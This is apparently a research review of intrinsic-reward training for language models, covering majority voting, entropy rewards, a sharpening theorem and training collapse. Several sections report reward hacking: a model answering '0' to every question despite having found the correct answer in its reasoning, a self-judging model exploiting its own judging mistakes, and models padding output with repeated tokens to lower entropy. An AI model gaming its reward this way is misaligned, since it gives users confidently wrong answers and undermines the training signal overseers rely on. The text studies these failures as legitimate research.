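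Prabhudesai and colleagues warn that a model can be confidently wrong and that "calibration errors can cause RENT to fail catastrophically". They consider it potentially dangerous to use such a method in the real world without safeguards. In their experiments, accuracy and confidence rose together during training, but that does not show that confident responses are the correct ones. They also found that, before training, confidence matched accuracy best near the end of the response and poorly for the tokens of the final answer alone. The match for the final answer is probably poor because the reasoning has already determined the answer, so the model writes it with near certainty whether it is right or wrong.

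### The sharpening theorem

He and colleagues explain the gains and the risk with one mechanism, which they call sharpening. They start from the usual objective for this kind of training,

maximize E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the model being trained, π_ref is a reference model, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best solution multiplies the reference probability of each response by exp(r(y)/β) and then rescales the results to add up to one. With a majority-vote reward, every response with the most common answer gets the factor e^(1/β), and the rest get the factor 1. If p is the total probability of the most common answer, each round multiplies its odds p/(1 − p) by e^(1/β).

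Suppose a wrong answer has probability 0.45, the right answer has 0.30, and other answers share the remaining 0.25. With β = 1, the factor is e, about 2.72.

| | Wrong answer | Right answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| After one round | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.14 |
| After two rounds | 0.86 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

If the two answers swapped places, the same calculation would raise the right answer from 0.45 to 0.86.

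Theorem 1 in the paper shows that the probability of the most common answer converges to 1 if that answer never changes and every update makes a minimum amount of progress. If every update reaches the best solution, the total probability of all other answers is eventually multiplied by e^(−1/β) each round. The lines of reasoning that lead to the most common answer keep the same probabilities relative to one another.

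He and colleagues checked this on four problems, training the model separately on each with 1,024 responses per vote. At the first step, the most common answer had between 7 and 15 percent of the votes, so the "majority" answer can have far less than half the votes. After 50 steps, the most common answer had between 98.5 and 99.8 percent.

The proof uses the latest model as the reference for the next round. If the reference were always the original model, the best solution in the illustration would stay at 0.69 however long training continued. Such a penalty restrains sharpening only if β is large enough. He and colleagues tested β = 0.005, which allows a factor of e^200, and it delayed collapse by only about 40 steps.

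The full proof by He and colleagues covers majority voting. For most of the other rewards, they sketch a proof that assumes more probable responses always earn higher rewards, which may not be true for token-level entropy. They acknowledge that self-certainty needs a separate analysis. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) also concludes that majority voting drives the probability of the most probable answer to 1, whether or not that answer is right.

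The theorem explains why accuracy rises at first. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) expect training on majority votes to help as long as the vote is more accurate than a single response. In the swapped version of the illustration, a large vote is almost always right while a single response is right 45 percent of the time, a gap of about 55 points. Training relies on this gap, and two rounds of sharpening shrink it to 14 points.

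But the theorem does not explain why accuracy later falls. If every problem kept its original winning answer, accuracy would rise to the share of problems where that answer was right and then level off.

### Rise and fall across five rewards

In the main experiments, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems and measured its accuracy on AIME and AMC problems. At first, training with majority voting matched or exceeded training with the true answers. Later, the voting reward kept rising while accuracy fell. Even with the most stable settings they found, the model collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

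The five rewards led to different failures:

- With self-certainty and majority voting, accuracy declined slowly, and the model did not collapse within one pass.
- With the probability reward, responses became too short. Multiplying probabilities penalizes length, because ten tokens with probability 0.9 have a product of 0.35, while a hundred have a product of 0.00003.
- With both entropy rewards, the model repeated itself. If 100 tokens have an average entropy of 0.5, adding 300 repeated tokens with an entropy of 0.01 reduces the average to 0.13 without making the reasoning any better.

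Larger votes made the model collapse sooner. With 32 responses per problem, it collapsed within 180 steps, and with 16, within 220. With eight or fewer, it remained stable for the whole pass. This makes sense when the model's favorite answer is wrong, because a larger vote picks that answer more reliably. In the illustration, if the other answers rarely repeat, the right answer wins about 24 percent of eight-response votes outright, compared with about 14 percent of 32-response votes. After one round of sharpening, it wins only about 2 percent of eight-response votes.

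The source model also affects when collapse occurs. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, but a Qwen model with extensive supervised training on reasoning kept its rewards more than 80 percent accurate throughout its run. Qwen3-1.7B stayed stable much longer than the larger Qwen3-4B.

He and colleagues call eventual collapse inevitable. Their results support a slightly weaker claim, because this Qwen model did not collapse during its run, and self-certainty remained stable with every number of responses they tested, although it brought little improvement. Longer runs might have collapsed.

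He and colleagues recorded when each of seven models collapsed, which they defined as the step at which fewer than 1 percent of the voting rewards agreed with the true rewards. That step ranged from 14 to 195. Models that took longer to collapse also gained more from later training with true answers. Using the timing of collapse to estimate this gain took 5.6 times fewer tokens than running the full training on every model, and it needed no labels.

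### One answer for every problem

A fall in reward accuracy below 1 percent means almost every response gets the wrong reward. Sharpening alone would not produce this, because problems that started with a correct winning answer would keep that answer. The model must have changed its winning answers, contrary to the theorem's first assumption.

*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports that after 846 steps of training with majority votes on science problems, Qwen2.5-3B answered 0 to questions about the mass of sucrose in a solution and the maximum speed of a wheel. All its responses to each question agreed, so it got the full reward. In both cases, the correct answer appeared in its reasoning, and the model then replaced it with 0. It could still solve the problems, but the reward depended only on whether its final answers matched each other.

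The correct answers to different problems have little in common, but a model can answer "0" to any of them. An update that makes 0 more likely on one problem can make it more likely on others through the shared parameters, and each further agreement earns another reward. Once every response is the same, all the rewards in the group are equal and none is above average, so the reward does not push the model away from the constant answer.

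*Co-rewarding* (2025) reports similar sharp declines with majority voting for three Qwen models trained on the MATH dataset. Its own method, which also uses votes on rephrased versions of each question, remained stable in the same experiments. Rephrasing can expose an answer that depends on a question's wording, but it cannot in principle rule out a constant answer, because a model that always answers 0 gives the same answer to the rephrased question.

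### Training on one problem at a time

To separate sharpening from effects between problems, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, using trajectory-level entropy. They tracked the answer the model gave when it always chose the most probable next token. After 100 passes, this answer was still right or still wrong on 22 problems, and the model had become more confident in it. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and one from right to wrong.

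Training can change an answer in this way because choosing the most probable token at each step does not always produce the most probable response overall. On the two problems the model learned to solve, its initial answer was wrong, but the highest-reward response was usually right, and training moved the model towards it. On the problem the model solved before training but not after, the highest-reward response alternated between right and wrong.

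He and colleagues then trained the model separately on six problems where the highest-reward response was usually wrong. Each time, they tested it on the two problems that had changed from wrong to right in the earlier experiment. Training strengthened the model's wrong answers to the six problems, but the model began to solve both test problems. Reinforcing an error on one problem can therefore correct an error on another. However, the test problems were favorable choices because correct responses to both already tended to receive high rewards. The experiment did not test the effect on other problems where the model's confidence favors a wrong answer.

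### Small training sets and wrong votes

The number of training problems has a large effect on whether the model collapses. He and colleagues trained the same model with majority voting on random sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, for 600 steps of 32 problems each. The model saw every problem 600 times with the smallest set and about once with the largest. It remained stable with 32 or 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. In three repetitions, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

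He and colleagues suggest that the model memorizes a small set through changes that barely affect its behavior elsewhere. After 600 steps on 32 problems, its KL divergence from the source model was 0.057, about half that with 512 problems. The training algorithm may offer another explanation. When all eight responses to a problem agree, their rewards are equal, and the problem no longer contributes to the update. The model quickly reached agreement on the 32 problems, so training largely stopped. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the responses disagree, which further change the shared parameters.

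Training was also stable when He and colleagues used the 40 problems of AMC 2023 for both training and testing. Accuracy on those problems rose and stayed high, and accuracy on AIME 2024 improved too. This may help explain why RENT, which mostly used 30 to 500 training problems, produced gains without reported collapse.

In the most surprising experiment, He and colleagues sampled 64 responses per problem from the source model and kept 32 problems on which the most common answer was wrong but had more than 40 percent of the votes. Training used votes of only eight responses, so one or two of the 32 votes were correct at a few early steps, but none were after step 100. (The experiment supports only the claim that almost all the initial preferences were wrong, though the paper's introduction says all were.) The model became increasingly confident in these wrong answers, yet its accuracy on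 AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

This resembles the experiment in which Tent improved an image classifier using only misclassified photographs. Rewarding a response with a wrong answer can still reinforce useful properties, such as finishing within the length limit and presenting the answer in the required format. Training may also make the model put more probability on its most likely answer across problems in general. If the right answer to a new problem has probability 0.45 and the next most likely answer has 0.30, one round of sharpening raises the model's expected accuracy on that problem from 45 to 69 percent. Training on wrong votes can therefore improve the model as long as its most likely answers to new problems are mostly right.

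He et al. did not separate these explanations. Training on the same 32 problems with a reward for format alone would show how much of the gain comes from better presentation. According to their summary of *No Free Lunch*, models improve at first because they learn the correct format, then get worse because they suppress uncertain transitional words that support reasoning. He et al. object that base models have higher entropy than models with supervised training but still collapse sooner. That comparison shows that high entropy doesn't guarantee stability, but it doesn't test whether suppressing those words harms a given model.

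Training can also make a model more accurate than its own initial majority vote. He et al. trained two models on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, then compared their accuracy with that of a majority vote over 1,024 responses from the source model. The figures are percentages.

| Model | Source model's vote | Single response after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.3 | 48.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 50.8 | 68.1 |

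The second column could not exceed the first if every problem had converged to its original winning answer, so some of those answers must have changed from wrong to right, presumably because training on one problem helped with another. This conflicts with the paper's broader claim that intrinsic rewards only amplify existing preferences. The evidence comes from 30 problems used for both training and testing, so it shows that such improvement is possible but not how common it is.

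### When questions share no direction for correction

These gains depend on an update from one problem helping the model with another. Piórczyński, Masarczyk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Representation-Based Test-Time Adaptation for Multimodal LLMs*, argue that this may fail for models that answer questions about images. They tested Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 765 multiple-choice questions about real-world scenes, first with clean images and then with heavy Gaussian noise. The model's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC (0.5 is chance) of 0.684 on clean images and 0.588 on noisy ones.

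The noise turned 168 answers from right to wrong. On these questions, the top-ranked wrong option led the correct one by 0.258 on average. The paper does not specify the unit. As a difference in probability, this would be a substantial lead, but as a difference in logits, it would make the wrong option only about 1.3 times as likely as the correct one. In either case, lowering the entropy on one of these questions alone would increase the lead and reinforce the mistake.

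If the model answers a question wrongly, the correction would have to come from training on other questions. In an image classifier, the output "dog" means the same thing for every picture, so training on clear pictures of dogs can also improve predictions on blurred ones. In a multiple-choice test, option A might mean "two cars" in one question and "turn left" in the next, so making the model more confident in A on the first question provides no evidence about whether A is right on the second. Training on different questions may still push the model toward the same harmful habit, since it could lower its entropy by always choosing A.

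The damage to the internal features also differs from image to image. The model divides an image into many visual tokens, and noise changes each one differently. Piórczyński and colleagues tried to restore the mean and spread of these tokens to their values for clean images. The more reliable variant of this correction recovered 9 to 15 percent of the lost accuracy in three models, averaged over 15 kinds of corruption. When they instead averaged all the tokens of an image into one vector, most of the individual changes canceled out. The same kind of correction then raised the accuracy of a simple scene classifier from 57.6 to 84.0 percent, compared with 94.5 percent for clean images. This may explain why adjusting a few shared quantities helps image classifiers more than a language model that reads every token.

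Piórczyński and colleagues measured confidence but did not run entropy minimization, so their conclusion that the method can only entrench these errors remains a prediction. The experiments with mathematics problems give reason for caution about that prediction, because the effects of training transferred between problems with unrelated answers. Piórczyński and colleagues accept that training could bring general improvements such as better formatting, but they expect confidence to be a poor guide because it is so weakly related to correctness.

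### Rewards checked outside the model

An external reward depends on something other than the model's confidence. For example, a computer can run a program against tests, check a formal proof with a proof assistant, or verify an integral numerically. Checking an answer this way may be much easier than finding it, and nobody has to supply the answer beforehand.

In the earlier illustration, an external check would reward the right answer even though it starts out less likely than the wrong one. With the same factor of e, the right answer's probability would rise from 0.30 to 0.54 after one round and 0.76 after two, while the wrong answer's would fall from 0.45 to 0.15 over the two rounds. But the model must first produce the right answer. If each response has a 0.30 probability of being right, at least one of eight will be right 94 percent of the time. If that probability is 0.01, the figure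 is only 8 percent, so a reward for correctness usually has nothing to reinforce.

He and colleagues trained two base models on 4,000 puzzles from Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. They compared rewards based on trajectory-level entropy, a program that checked the arithmetic, and the model's own judgment of whether its solution was correct. The self-judgment reward led to higher accuracy than the entropy reward for both models. The accuracy of these judgments fell around step 200, as the model began to exploit its own mistakes as a judge, then recovered and stayed above 50 percent.

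He et al. classify this self-verification as an external reward because checking a solution to the puzzle is easier than finding one. But the model decides which solutions get the reward, so the same error could affect both its solution and its judgment. Only the program's reward is independent of the model. The quality of self-verification also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model improved from above 60 percent to above 80 percent accuracy with either of two checking prompts, whereas the base version succeeded with only one.

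External checks can also miss errors, as when a program passes every test but fails on an input that the tests do not cover. Rewarding the model for this program would make it more likely to repeat the error, much as rewarding a wrong majority answer would. But unlike a majority vote, the tests do not become easier to pass when the model's answers agree with each other, and a person can add the missing case.
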